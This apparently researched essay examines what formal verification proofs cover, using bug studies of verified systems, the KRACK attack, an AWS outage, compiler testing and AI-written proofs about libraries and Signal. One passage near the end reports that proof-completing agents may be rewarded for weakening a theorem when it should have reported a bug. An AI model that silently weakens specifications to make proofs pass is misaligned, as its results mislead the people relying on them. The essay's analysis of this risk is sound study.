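| Location | Bugs | Example |
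|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, the code that connects the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A crash at the wrong moment makes Verdi lose data |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification lets a server carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool accepts incorrect programs |
| Protocols | 0 | |

Verdi saves a snapshot of its data after every 1,000 events. Its shim layer erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps destroyed data. Another bug let a client insert extra commands into a request, because the server used line breaks to separate commands but did not check for line breaks inside the client's data.

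One crash happened in code that Verdi's tools had generated from proved source code. When a server that was more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up, a function on the leading server called itself for each missing entry until it ran out of stack memory. The proof did not cover how much memory the function would need.

The researchers demonstrated the gap in IronFleet's specification by changing seven lines of code to switch off the part that ignores repeated requests. The altered program still passed every proof. If a client resent a request to add 1 to a counter, the server could now add 1 twice. IronFleet's developers already knew about the gap and did not consider it a bug, because their definition of consistency did not cover repeated requests. They added a comment to the code to make this clear.

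Fonseca and colleagues looked for mistakes in the protocols, which are notoriously hard to implement, and found none. In one year of bug reports from four systems without such proofs, they found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. Those systems are much larger and have many more users, so the bug counts are not directly comparable. But there is also good reason to expect fewer bugs in proved code because, as the researchers explain, a bug there can survive only if the developers make a second mistake, in the specification or the tools, that hides the first. IronFleet had the least unproved code of the three prototypes, and the researchers found no bugs in its shim layer.

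### Tools and runtimes

Two mistakes in IronFleet's tools caused its build tool to accept any program, even one that asserted something false. The package included a 64-bit prover, the program that searches for proofs, with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed when it started. The build tool then received a message reporting no errors, followed by one reporting the crash, but it stopped reading after the first. The developers fixed both problems after the researchers reported them.

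A proved program may also depend on a runtime, the supporting code that manages memory and files while the program runs. In April 2026, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described a test of lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library that ten AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is that, for any data *d* smaller than a gigabyte,

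decompress(compress(*d*)) = *d*.

The tester removed the theorems and documentation because an AI agent looking for bugs might give up early if it knew the code was formally verified. The agent used fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs. After more than 105 million runs, it had found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code.

It did find one in Lean's runtime. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24 bytes. It calculates this sum with 64-bit numbers, which start again from zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If a ZIP file claims to contain 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum becomes

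(2⁶⁴ − 1) + 24 = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which the computer stores as 23.

The runtime reserves 23 bytes and then tries to read far more data into them, overwriting whatever comes next in memory. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this. When the tester published the results, the bug affected every version of Lean 4 released so far, and a fix was pending.

The agent also found that a ZIP file could crash lean-zip if its stated size was falsely set to several exabytes. The code that reads ZIP archives tried to reserve that much memory without checking the size. Nobody had proved anything about this part of the program.

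### The key that Wi-Fi devices installed twice

WPA2, a widely used security protocol for Wi-Fi, starts with a four-message handshake in which a device and an access point, such as a home router, agree on a secret key. Matthew Green's *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) recounts that a 2005 paper had proved the key would stay secret even if an attacker tampered with or replayed the messages. Other researchers had proved that the encryption was secure as long as nobody reused a nonce with the same key. A nonce is a number that should be used only once, and WPA2 devices produce nonces by counting up from a starting value.

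In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK, an attack that makes a device repeat its nonces:

1. The access point sends the third message. The device installs the key, sets its nonce to 0 and sends the fourth message to confirm.
2. The attacker blocks the confirmation. The device begins to send encrypted data.
3. The access point assumes that its third message got lost and sends it again.
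4. The device installs the same key again and resets its nonce to 0, so its next messages reuse earlier nonces.

The encryption combines each message with a stream of bits that depends only on the key and the nonce. If two messages *m*₁ and *m*₂ use the same stream *s*, the encrypted versions are *c*₁ = *m*₁ ⊕ *s* and *c*₂ = *m*₂ ⊕ *s*, where ⊕ gives 1 wherever two bits differ and 0 wherever they match. An attacker who combines them gets

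*c*₁ ⊕ *c*₂ = *m*₁ ⊕ *m*₂.

The stream has cancelled out. If the attacker knows or can guess *m*₁, they can work out *m*₂ without the key.

KRACK did not contradict either proof. The key stayed secret, and the attacker could not impersonate anyone during the handshake. But the analysis of the handshake did not describe when a device should install the key, so it could not rule out installing the key twice. The encryption proofs assumed that nonces would never repeat. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) points out that nobody had proved that the handshake and encryption were secure together. Vanhoef discovered the problem while rereading the Wi-Fi code of the OpenBSD operating system and wondering what would happen if the function that installs the key ran twice.

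The first repairs relied on informal arguments. Vanhoef and Piessens suggested countermeasures, and the standards body IEEE adopted a slightly different one, but in 2018 the two researchers found ways around both. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11’s WPA2*, then built the first model of the design detailed enough to reveal KRACK. It covered the handshake, the encryption and features that interact with them, such as power-saving sleep mode. It also let the attacker exploit repeated nonces, which most symbolic models rule out by assuming perfect encryption.

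The model allowed the attacks when it included no countermeasures. Cremers and colleagues proved that, with certain later countermeasures, the keys stayed secret and the handshake still confirmed both parties' identities. The IEEE had already added countermeasures to its draft standard by then. The proof gave the IEEE a better reason to trust that decision, but there is no sign that it changed it.

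### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, customers in Amazon's Northern Virginia region lost access to DynamoDB for almost three hours. Some other services did not recover until the next afternoon. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to software that manages DynamoDB's entries in DNS, the system that translates names into the numerical addresses of machines.

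One program, the Planner, regularly produces a new plan for directing traffic to DynamoDB's machines. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply these plans independently, so that updates can continue if one copy fails. The outage began with an unlikely sequence of events:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied, but then fell far behind while trying to make its updates.
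2. A second Enactor applied a much newer plan and started deleting old ones.
3. The first Enactor, relying on its outdated check, replaced the newer plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor deleted that plan because it was so old. DynamoDB's main address in the region now led nowhere.

The Enactors should have recovered by applying the next plan, but every further update failed. Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer, explained in a talk transcribed by Kazuya, in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, that each update also records the previous plan so that engineers can go back to it, and the code could not handle a previous plan that no longer existed. Engineers had to repair the entries by hand. Even after those repairs, the software that manages EC2's servers collapsed under a backlog of work. AWS's design models had not captured this kind of overload failure.

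Howard said that AWS had formal models of many other parts of DynamoDB, but not of this one. After the outage, engineers wrote a TLA+ model of it with the help of Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant. The model showed that the original design was correct, but the code had drifted from that design in small details over the years. Howard therefore did not think an earlier model would necessarily have prevented the outage. Only a comparison of the design with the code could have revealed the problem.

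The engineers used Amazon Q to make this comparison. Some of the differences it found were deliberate simplifications in the model, but others had led to the failure. The team corrected the code and repeated the analysis. Howard said this gave them the confidence to turn the automation back on in every region, which they had done by 28 October. The TLA+ model therefore influenced a release decision, although a comparison by an AI assistant is much weaker evidence than a refinement proof.

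### Secrets that leak through timing

Most proofs about software model memory as a table of addresses and values. On a real processor, reading a value takes time, and it takes less if the value is in the cache, a small, fast memory that programs often share.

Suppose a program looks up entry *k* in a table, where *k* is a secret number from 0 to 15. Before the lookup, an attacker's program fills 16 parts of the cache with its own data. The lookup pushes out the data in one of those parts. The attacker then times reading each piece back, and the slow one reveals *k*. The first program has returned the right answer and written nothing to the attacker's memory, so it can satisfy its specification while giving away the secret.

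To save time, a processor starts some instructions before determining whether they should run, and discards the results if they should not. The discarded work can still leave traces in the cache, which the Spectre and Meltdown attacks exploited. Intel's proofs that its execution clusters calculated correct results did not rule out such traces, so engineers later had to adapt the proofs.

seL4's confidentiality proof also leaves out timing leaks. Programmers can reduce the risk with coding rules, for example by never letting a secret determine which address a program reads, but this protects only code that follows the rules.

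### How a proved compiler compared with the others

The best evidence that proof removes errors from the parts it covers comes from C compilers, because researchers could run the same tests on a formally verified compiler and on ordinary ones. They built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, then compiled each program with several compilers and compared what the compiled versions output. If one version's output differed from the rest, the compiler that produced it probably had a bug.

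"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" (2011) reported 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler tested had bugs, including CompCert, the formally verified compiler that Airbus later began to introduce. According to Fonseca and colleagues, 11 of the bugs were in CompCert.

Six of CompCert's bugs made it produce incorrect programs, and all six were in its front end, an early stage of compilation that the proof did not yet cover. For example, one program checked whether −1 was less than or equal to a value that could only be 0 or 1, and the compiled version evaluated this as false. Two other bugs arose because CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. The assembler, which turns the compiler's output into machine code, rejected instructions that exceeded the limit, so these bugs could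 not cause wrong results.

A compiler's middle stages rearrange and optimise a program. The researchers found bugs in these stages in every compiler they tested except CompCert, whose middle stages had been proved correct. They spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert. By early 2011, its development version was the only compiler they had tested for which Csmith could not find a program that it compiled incorrectly.

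Random testing cannot prove that no bugs remain, but it had found errors in each commercial compiler within hours. The remaining errors in CompCert were also in places its developers could identify from the limits of the proof. Partly because of these reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover more of the front end.

### What should "formally verified" mean?

AI models have made proofs much easier to produce, but people disagree about what those proofs establish. In 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, reported that an AI model had described one of the company's software packages in Lean and sometimes TLA+, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Some readers concluded that anyone could verify software with a short prompt. Others objected that nobody knew what these proofs covered.

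In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) consider the objection half right. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells formal verification. They accept that the bugs were real, but point out that an AI model may describe the code incorrectly, for instance by leaving out what happens after an error. A proof about this description would not reveal the omission.

In one benchmark, researchers asked Claude for a TLA+ specification of etcd's version of the Raft protocol. Claude returned what was essentially the specification from the original Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with etcd. Specifications from leading AI models scored close to 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real code.

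A theorem can also fail to mean what its author intended. Researchers asked an AI model to translate into Lean the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

Tolmach and Klaus want tools to translate code into formal descriptions using fixed rules that people can check and correct. They also want people to review the specifications. Their company would benefit from demand for this work, but their examples come from other researchers.

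Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, would drop the term "formally verified software" and instead name the properties proved about a particular system. When proofs were rare, reviewers examined them closely and researchers' reputations depended on proving something important. Keles argues that AI models have increased the number of proofs so much that readers can no longer rely on either safeguard. Bug reports are easier to trust because a person can read one and see what went wrong, whereas a mistake in a definition can make a proof worthless without any visible sign.

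I think Keles is right about the wording. "The WPA2 handshake is secure" sounds like a promise about Wi-Fi traffic, while "the handshake keeps the key secret" leads readers to ask what devices then do with the key. But better wording would not reveal that an AI model had described the wrong program, so the checks that Tolmach and Klaus recommend are needed too.

Keles also wants every discussion of a proof to make clear what somebody has proved, what they have not proved and what they have taken on trust. seL4 already publishes a list of its assumptions. For lean-zip, the answers could look like this:

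| Question | Answer for lean-zip |
|---|---|
| What does the proof establish? | Among other things, decompression reverses compression for data smaller than a gigabyte |
| Which code does it cover? | Compression and decompression, but not the code that reads ZIP archives |
| How does the proved program relate to the one that runs? | Lean translates the proved program into C |
| What does the proof take on trust? | Lean's proof checker and runtime, the translation into C, the C compiler, the operating system and the hardware |
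| What does the main theorem leave out? | How much time and memory the program needs |
| Has anyone tested the assumptions? | Yes, and fuzzing exposed a bug in the runtime |

A list like this can include only the assumptions somebody has noticed, so engineers also need to test the boundary between proved and unproved code. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit to do this, and it can detect 13 of the 16 bugs they found. Some of its tests deliberately make a proof fail and check that the verification tools report the failure.

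## How strong is the evidence, and what made a guarantee matter to a decision?

Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs in systems that other people had formally verified. Outside checks like this are rare. Most accounts of what formal methods changed come from the engineers who chose them or from those engineers' employers, and few companies want to publicise a failed attempt.

In *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2020) call the evidence for the usefulness of formal methods scarce and largely anecdotal. They list 32 earlier studies, most based on personal experience, opinions, individual cases or summaries of other work. They judge only one unfavourable to formal methods and label only two as experiments.

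### Two contractors and a security gate

*Producing More Reliable Software* (Widmaier, Smidts and Huang, 2000) describes a controlled comparison in which both contractors did badly. A customer gave them the same specification, budget and schedule for a small program that controls a gate. The program reads a visitor's card, checks a four-digit code and decides whether to open it. At least 99% of transactions had to finish without a serious failure, such as letting in someone with an invalid card.

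One contractor followed a conventional process rated at the second-highest of five maturity levels. The other used Specware, a tool that generates C++ code from formal specifications. Researchers at the University of Maryland then ran 7,000 tests based on how people would use the gate. They estimated a success rate of 56% for the conventional program and 77% for the formal one.

The customer had deliberately put two faults in the specification. The formal team found both while analysing the requirements, and the conventional team found neither. But the formal team did not document and remove them. Widmaier and colleagues estimate that doing so could have raised the formal team's success rate to 98%, still just below the target.

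The formal team had also planned to prove theorems about its specification, but a bug in Specware's code generator took up the time, so the experiment tested formal specification rather than proof. Skill may also explain part of the difference, because two senior scientists did all the formal development, while a junior engineer on the conventional team got stuck on unfamiliar tools.

Miller reports in *Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods* that Rockwell Collins tested proof by planting two subtle errors in the microcode of its AAMP5 processor before researchers tried to prove part of it correct. The proofs exposed both errors, but nobody checked whether testers would have caught them too.

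### An air-traffic system built partly with formal methods

Pfleeger and Hatton (1997), in *Investigating the influence of formal methods*, studied a larger and more realistic project. The British company Praxis had built CDIS, which shows air-traffic controllers in London information about flights, weather and airport equipment. The system has nearly 200,000 lines of C, according to Finney (1998). Praxis used formal methods regularly and wanted to know how they had affected the code, so it gave researchers access to its fault records. Praxis had designed some modules formally and others informally, so the researchers could compare the two within one system.

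According to a summary by Tian (2014) in *Empirical Software Engineering*, inspections found 340 faults, unit tests 725, and system and acceptance tests 2,200. Before delivery, formally and informally designed modules did not differ significantly in how many changes they needed. However, unit tests found fewer faults in the formal modules, and those modules also did better after delivery.

The good results could not all be credited to formal design. Praxis used informal methods for the user interface, so the formally and informally designed modules did different jobs and may have differed in difficulty. An audit also found that the code generally had a simple structure with largely independent parts, which Pfleeger and Hatton did not attribute to any particular design method. Tian describes the overall result as inconclusive, with some signs in favour of formal methods.

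Praxis also gave up its plan to set out, for the most critical modules, what would have to be proved to show that the design followed the specification. The operations in the design did not correspond clearly to those in the specification, so the team never connected the two formally. It did attempt some proofs about the network software, and these exposed a timing-related fault that Finney says testing would have missed.

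Finney also examined IBM's well-known claims about CICS, its software for processing business transactions. IBM had specified 37,000 lines of new or changed code in Z, a formal specification language. It reported a 9% saving in development costs and about 2.5 times fewer customer-reported problems than in code specified without Z.

IBM did not publish the full calculation, so Finney had to reconstruct it. Suppose that fixing a problem costs *c*, and that there are *x* problems per thousand lines in the Z code and *y* in the other code. IBM's saving then appears to be

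*c* × 37 × (*y* − *x*).

This formula omits the time engineers spent learning Z and writing the specifications, so the true saving could have been much smaller or even negative. The other code probably also included old modules with years of problem reports, while the figure for customer problems covered only the first eight months after release.

### What the surveys add

Surveys cover more projects, but they mostly collect the views of people who already work with formal methods. *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993) covers 12 industrial cases, and *Verification & Formal Methods* (Woodcock et al., 2009) has data on 62 projects.

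*The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) received replies from 130 of the 170 experts invited. Among respondents, 64% called the impact on industrial software development a partial success, 3% a success and 32% a failure or partial failure. Most thought that formal methods paid for themselves in the medium and long term, but one commented that "the benefits cannot be quantified clearly".

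When the experts chose from a list of obstacles to wider use of formal methods, 72% selected engineers' lack of training, and only 13% selected the possibility that other approaches work better. Engineers who had tried formal methods and stopped might have answered differently.

Gleirscher and Marmsoler surveyed 216 practitioners and researchers. Respondents generally intended to use formal methods more than they had in the past, although they found the methods hard to use. Their stated intentions are only weak evidence of what they will do at work.

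ter Beek and colleagues include statements from companies. Byron Cook of AWS says that many of the company's leaders were sceptical in 2016 but changed their minds after successes in cryptography, identity, storage and virtualisation. This is useful because it describes a change of opinion, though Cook founded the group responsible for the work. ter Beek and colleagues wrote their paper partly to persuade universities to teach formal methods, and chose examples they knew. They acknowledge that they know of only one full analysis of costs and benefits, for railways, and call for more empirical studies.

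Recent research has not closed this gap. *On the Impact of Formal Verification on Software Development* (Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied users of the verification language Dafny with grounded theory, a method for building explanations from qualitative data. A study of this kind can show how verification changes a programmer's job, but not how many bugs it prevents or how much money it saves.

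### The cases side by side

Rockwell Collins's AAMP7G processor, which can run programs with different security levels at the same time, is another unusually well-documented case. Miller reports that engineers proved a separation theorem, which says that a program's data can be affected only by data that the program is allowed to interact with. Evaluators from the US National Security Agency compared the formal model with the processor's trusted microcode line by line, and the certification authorities reran the proof on their own copy of the prover. In 2005 the processor received a certificate to handle unclassified and top-secret data together, based largely on this proof.

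| Case | What engineers described | What they left out | Decision | How the link is recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB replication | Copying and recovery | The code | Repair a design | Designer's account of the bugs and repairs |
| MongoDB synchronisation | Rules for merging changes | The rest of the product | Repair a design | Engineers call the bug the deciding factor |
| Microsoft's CCF | Elections and the shared transaction list | Customers' applications | Repair a design | Team's account |
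| TLS 1.3 | Messages and keys | The code | Repair a design | Researchers' account and published drafts |
| S3 consistency | The cache and its witness | An unclear share of the code | Permit a riskier design | Company accounts that do not say what would have happened otherwise |
| RSA on Graviton2 | The result of each function | Leaks through timing | Permit a riskier design | Team's account, including why it held back a faster version |
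| Facebook's News Feed | Threads, locks and shared data | Some possible races | Permit a riskier design | Statement by an engineer who used the tool |
| seL4 interrupts | The kernel's behaviour | Hardware and timing | Restructure for checking | Designers name the alternatives |
| Nitro Isolation Engine | Separation of virtual machines | Some commands, the compiler and the hardware | Restructure for checking | Company account that also gives other motives |
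| Airbus unit proof | Individual functions | Timing and how functions work together | Drop another check | Company account of an agreement with authorities |
| Intel Core i7 | Calculations in each core | The rest of the chip | Drop another check | Team's account of a management decision |
| Android | Use of memory | Program logic and mistakes in unsafe blocks | Set a general rule | Published policy and reasons |
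| Windows drivers | Rules for calling the kernel | Interactions between threads | Set a general rule | Published certification requirements |
| ShardStore | Results and stored data | Crashes during simultaneous requests | Block or allow a release | Team's account |
| Signal's ratchet | Crashes and arithmetic | Most other behaviour of the code | Block or allow a release | Company account and public repository |
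| DynamoDB's DNS updates | The design | A proof that the code matches it | Block or allow a release | One engineer's talk |
| AAMP7G | Separation of programs' data | The processor's other functions | Block or allow a release | Company account of a government certificate |
| AWS lock-free data structure | Safety | Liveness | None recorded | Report of "improved confidence" |
| MongoDB log checking | How machines learn which writes are committed | Periods with two leaders | None, and the team abandoned the project | Team's account |
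| WPA2 countermeasures | The handshake, encryption and related features | Weaknesses in the encryption itself, apart from repeated nonces | None recorded | The draft standard already had countermeasures |

In most rows, the people who did the formal work, or their employer, also supplied the evidence that it mattered. The published TLS drafts are an exception.

### Which conditions mattered?

The table can show that a condition was unnecessary, since one decision made without it is enough. But most of the cases are included because formal work changed something, so the table cannot show that any set of conditions guarantees an effect.

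Timing affected how much a result mattered. TLS 1.3 was still a draft when researchers found the attack, so changing it was relatively easy. The WPA2 proof came after the standards body had chosen countermeasures. Facebook's developers ignored an overnight list of problems but later fixed problems reported during code review. A late result can still matter if engineers can update the product, as Signal did within about a week of learning of a flaw. Hardware mistakes are much harder to correct, and ter Beek and colleagues cite an estimate that a design error in one Intel chipset cost $700 million.

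Counterexamples led to several of the design repairs. A clear numerical answer can also be enough to change a design, as when seL4's engineers added interrupt checks after an analysis gave them an upper limit on response times. But the seL4 and Nitro teams also restructured their software before they had any proof, because they expected to need one.

Sometimes engineers find errors just by writing the formal description. At Rockwell Collins, formal work on a flight-control system found 26 errors, only 17 of them with the model checker. The company's engineers judged that traditional methods could have missed 13 of those 17, but that only one was unlikely to be found by those methods.

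**A description short enough to read** explains the cases least well. AWS's design models and ShardStore's reference models were short, and Airbus's contracts can be only a few lines long. But Intel's invariant had about 800 parts, and driver developers could use Microsoft's tool without reading its rules. CDIS's engineers struggled to get an overview of its 1,200-page specification, but still used it to design the software, write tests and manage changes.

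Decision-makers need to understand what the result covers. An Android manager can choose Rust without knowing how its compiler works, but has to know which errors the compiler rules out.

**Effort and cost.** Airbus replaced tests with proofs that were easier to repeat, and MongoDB abandoned log checking because it took too much work. But seL4's proof took about nine times as long as writing the kernel. Miller says the AAMP7G proof was probably Rockwell Collins's most expensive formal project, and also one of its most important because several later products depended on it.

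Teams could justify such costs by the damage a failure might do, but they rarely published estimates of that damage or of how much the proof reduced the risk. Without those estimates, almost any decision can look worthwhile afterwards.

The effort a first attempt takes can also be a poor guide to later projects. Verifying the AAMP5 took 308 hours per instruction, while a later processor took about 38. The later processor was simpler and its designers had planned for verification, but the team also reused earlier work and had learned to write the specifications on its own. The National Academies similarly warn that formal methods work best on software designed with proof in mind and are hard to apply to older code.

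**Authority to act.** Tim Rath could repair DynamoDB's design because he had created it, and Intel's managers could end separate simulation work. In the expert survey, one respondent said that a company needs a "local champion" who can motivate colleagues and overcome internal obstacles. But the researchers who found the attacks on TLS and Signal had no power to change either protocol. The TLS working group had the authority to change TLS but chose not to fix a second problem that researchers reported.

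The importance of authority seems to depend on the form of the result. The outside researchers could persuade others because they had specific attacks that anyone with the right expertise could check. A successful proof gives a decision-maker no such example, so they need another reason to trust it. Intel relied on proof only after years of using it alongside simulation. Airbus had to convince its regulators, and the AAMP7G's evaluators reran the proof themselves.

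## Which parts of a frontier AI developer's systems can be specified and proved now?

The seL4 and Core i7 proofs took about 20 person-years each. Few companies would consider putting that much work into proving the software that trains an AI model or serves it to customers. AI models have since greatly reduced the work a proof takes. According to Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps by itself in 2025, but an expert still had to manage the project. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both published machine-checked proofs, written mostly by AI models, about widely used software.

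### How Anthropic and Theorem turned tests into proofs

OSS-Fuzz is a Google project that runs fuzzing on open-source libraries. Each library has one or more entry points, short functions that pass a block of bytes to the library. An entry point for an image library might look like this:

```c
int test_one_input(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    Image *img = decode(data, size);
    if (img) {
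        assert(img->width > 0);
        free_image(img);
    }
    return 0;
}
```

A fuzzer repeatedly calls an entry-point function with different inputs and watches for crashes. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), researchers from Anthropic and the company Theorem describe using such tests as specifications. For each entry point, the theorem is that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. There are more than 2^(500 million) such inputs, so no fuzzer could try them all.

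Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, a proof assistant. Rocq's kernel, the part that checks each proof step, checked them against the theorems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points in 123 libraries and took a few weeks. Keles puts their length at a billion lines of Rocq. That is too much to review by hand, but the proofs don't need human review if the kernel and the theorems are right.

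By reusing the tests, the researchers avoided writing 239 specifications from scratch, because the libraries' developers had already decided which functions to call and what to assert.

Claude also found and patched bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes and the specifications of programs that Claude could not prove correct.

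The theorems assume a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified description of Linux. They do not cover functions that the entry point never calls. They also do not show that the program's output is correct, so an image library that swapped red and blue would pass. seL4's proof took much longer partly because it established what the kernel does, a far stronger property than the absence of crashes.

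Most servers do not use RISC-V processors. These proofs do not apply to the same source code compiled for another processor, because the compiled program is different. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about a complete program for x86, the processor family from Intel and AMD. x86 is much more widely used than RISC-V but has a more complicated instruction set. Human experts guided the AI models in that project, and Leip believes the proof is the first of its kind to be published.

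### Proving Signal's machine code

The Signal proofs described earlier covered either a design model or a few properties of the code. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, connect the protocol's security to the instructions that an Arm processor runs. They work at Google DeepMind and Google, and their system divides the task into four parts:

1. A person works with an AI agent to write a specification in Lean and approves the result.
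2. A formal description of the processor defines what each instruction does.
3. A team of AI agents searches for proofs without human help.
4. Lean's kernel checks each proof against the approved specification, and the system rejects any that fail.

The proofs cover PQXDH, the handshake that starts a conversation, and the Triple Ratchet, which combines Signal's older ratchet with its quantum-resistant one. They show that the handshake's key stays secret and that the two parties are who they claim to be. They also show that someone who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages and will later lose access to new ones.

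The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, according to the paper. In the company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) say only that there were over three million. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and the description of the processor. That is one trusted line for every 250 lines of proof, but still three times the length of seL4's C code in 2009. A mistake in the trusted lines could mean that a valid proof doesn't apply to the real program, as happened when CompCert's description of a PowerPC processor left out a limit.

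EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the researchers examined a small program built around Signal's library. The program sets up conversations between two people and exchanges messages, so the proofs do not cover the rest of the library.

Chaudhuri and colleagues proved these properties without modifying Signal's library, whereas the designers of seL4 and the Nitro Isolation Engine shaped their software for proof from the start. The National Academies' warning that formal methods are hard to apply to older code may therefore matter less now, at least for code as compact and carefully written as Signal's.

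### Why choosing the specification is now harder than proving it

Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (December 2025) that writing proofs suits AI models unusually well, because if a model invents a false step, the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again, so the mistake does no damage. He expected the difficulty to move to writing specifications, where no such checker exists.

An AI model can often make a proof succeed by proving something weaker. Tolmach and Klaus point out that training an agent to complete proofs may reward it for weakening the theorem when it should have reported a bug. In one study they cite, Lean accepted 89.5% of an agent's formal statements of graduate-level mathematics, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another, AI models that judged specifications missed a quarter of the faulty ones. This is a good reason for a person to approve the specification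 before the proof search begins, as in AlphaProof Code.

A program's code does not always show what the program should do. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues) describes an agent that infers properties from the names, comments and documentation in Python code, then tests them on generated inputs. The agent found, for example, that a NumPy function sometimes returned negative numbers from a distribution that contains only positive ones, and NumPy's maintainers accepted a fix.

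The agent also reported that a function for calculating the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function supports different calendars. The property was reasonable but wrong for that function, and only the maintainers could determine that.

The agent produced 984 reports. Maaz and colleagues reviewed 50 of them and judged 56% to be real bugs. With a sample that small, the overall rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 70%. When they had an AI model rank all the reports, 86% of the top-scoring ones were valid.

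Crashes are easier to specify because everyone agrees that they are bad. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) studies logic bugs, which break a program's unwritten rules and rarely cause the failures that automatic tools look for. The researchers compared four ways of using AI models to find these bugs, and the simplest worked best. But finding a bug this way does not produce a written rule that covers every other case.

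### What could an AI developer specify?

The two large projects above concern other people's software. The clearest example of a frontier developer using formal descriptions to repair its own software is the 16 bug fixes that Boris Cherny reported for the Claude Agent SDK, a package for building AI agents. Some of the bugs involved the timing of simultaneous events.

RAND, a US research organisation, drew on 23 experts for a June 2026 report on the rest of a developer's infrastructure. According to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), RAND was trying to determine whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the systems on which AI runs. Much of this software does ordinary work, such as sorting requests or controlling access to files, and engineers can specify it without defining good behaviour for an AI model.

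| Part of the system | A property that engineers can state | What could go wrong even if it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Inference server | Each reply goes to the customer who made the request | The reply is false or harmful |
| GPU kernel | No two threads use the same memory without coordination | The kernel calculates the wrong result |
| Storage for model weights | Only approved programs can read the weights | An approved program has a bug |
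| Isolation of jobs | One job cannot read or change another's memory | Information leaks through timing |
| AI agent's permissions | The agent never sends a file outside the company | The agent sends a colleague the wrong file |

### Inference servers

An inference server runs an AI model for many customers at once. In March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* (2023) traces this to a library that managed connections to a cache, and the sequence is short enough to write down:

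1. The server asks the cache for Alice's data.
2. Something cancels Alice's request before the server collects the answer.
3. The server reuses the connection for Bob's request.
4. Bob receives Alice's data, which was still waiting there.

A model checker would find this run almost at once in a small design model with two customers, one connection and a cancellation step that can happen at any time. The hard part is remembering to include cancellation. OpenAI fixed the library and added a runtime check that cached data belongs to the user who requested it, which enforces the property without a proof.

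Engineers must make some decisions before they can specify other properties. Tolmach and Klaus list some of the questions to answer before proving anything about a queue shared by several threads, such as whether items must leave in the order they arrived and whether the program can run out of memory. Strict order may be undesirable for an inference server, since a short request could wait behind a very long one.

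An engineer might also want to specify that one customer's answer never depends on who else is using the server, a rule that ordinary servers break. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, reports that an AI model given the same prompt 1,000 times with deliberate randomness turned off produced 80 different answers. The server grouped requests into batches, and the batch size affected the order in which it added numbers.

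Order matters because computers round. In the common 32-bit format, numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1.

When the researchers made the order independent of the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the server was slower. They tested this property but did not prove it. A developer has to decide whether the property is worth the lost speed.

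### GPU kernels and compilers

A GPU kernel is a small program that thousands of threads run at once on a graphics processor. It is unrelated to an operating-system kernel like seL4. AI developers write many GPU kernels by hand to speed up training and inference, and increasingly have AI models write them.

Data races in GPU kernels are a natural target for proof. A race needs only two threads, so a tool can examine two threads with arbitrary identities and assume that the others might do anything to shared memory. If those two can never race, no pair can, however many threads the kernel has. Betts, Chong and colleagues used this method in *GPUVerify* (2012).

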